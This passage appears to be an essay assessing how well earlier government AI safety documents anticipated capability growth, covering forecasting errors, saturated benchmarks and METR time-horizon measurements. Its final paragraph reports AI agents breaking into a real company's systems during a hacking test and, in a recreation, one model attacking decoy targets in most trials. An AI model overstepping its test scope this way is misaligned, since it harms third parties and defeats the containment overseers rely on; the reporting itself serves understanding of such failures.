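The documents understated how hard it would be to predict when capabilities would arrive. In 2023, British officials wrote that progress had surprised forecasters in some areas but fallen short in others, and the international experts left open how fast it might be. Since then, on the measures that METR and AISI track, nearly all the errors have been underestimates, including those by AISI, which the British government created to avoid being surprised. AISI knew that hacking ability was coming, but it didn't predict that a test designed to remain difficult for some time would be passed on its first use.

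The documents also relied too heavily on measurement. They proposed testing as the answer to poor prediction, which assumes that a good test can show how capable a model is once it exists. By 2026 many tests could no longer do so. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and without the token limit, the models AISI tests succeed so often on its shorter tasks that it can't calculate a horizon at all. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on a test of abstract reasoning and 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. A score of 100% doesn't show how much more a model can do. Metavert's extension of METR's trend projects that models will complete week-long tasks by late 2026, but METR has no tasks long enough to check this.

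The governments focused mostly on what would happen once companies released their models, although the Bletchley session on unpredictable advances asked developers to test in secure conditions. In July 2026 the harm came earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation of its systems, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It later recreated the conditions with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, but it had not foreseen that they would do so to a real company's systems during a test.
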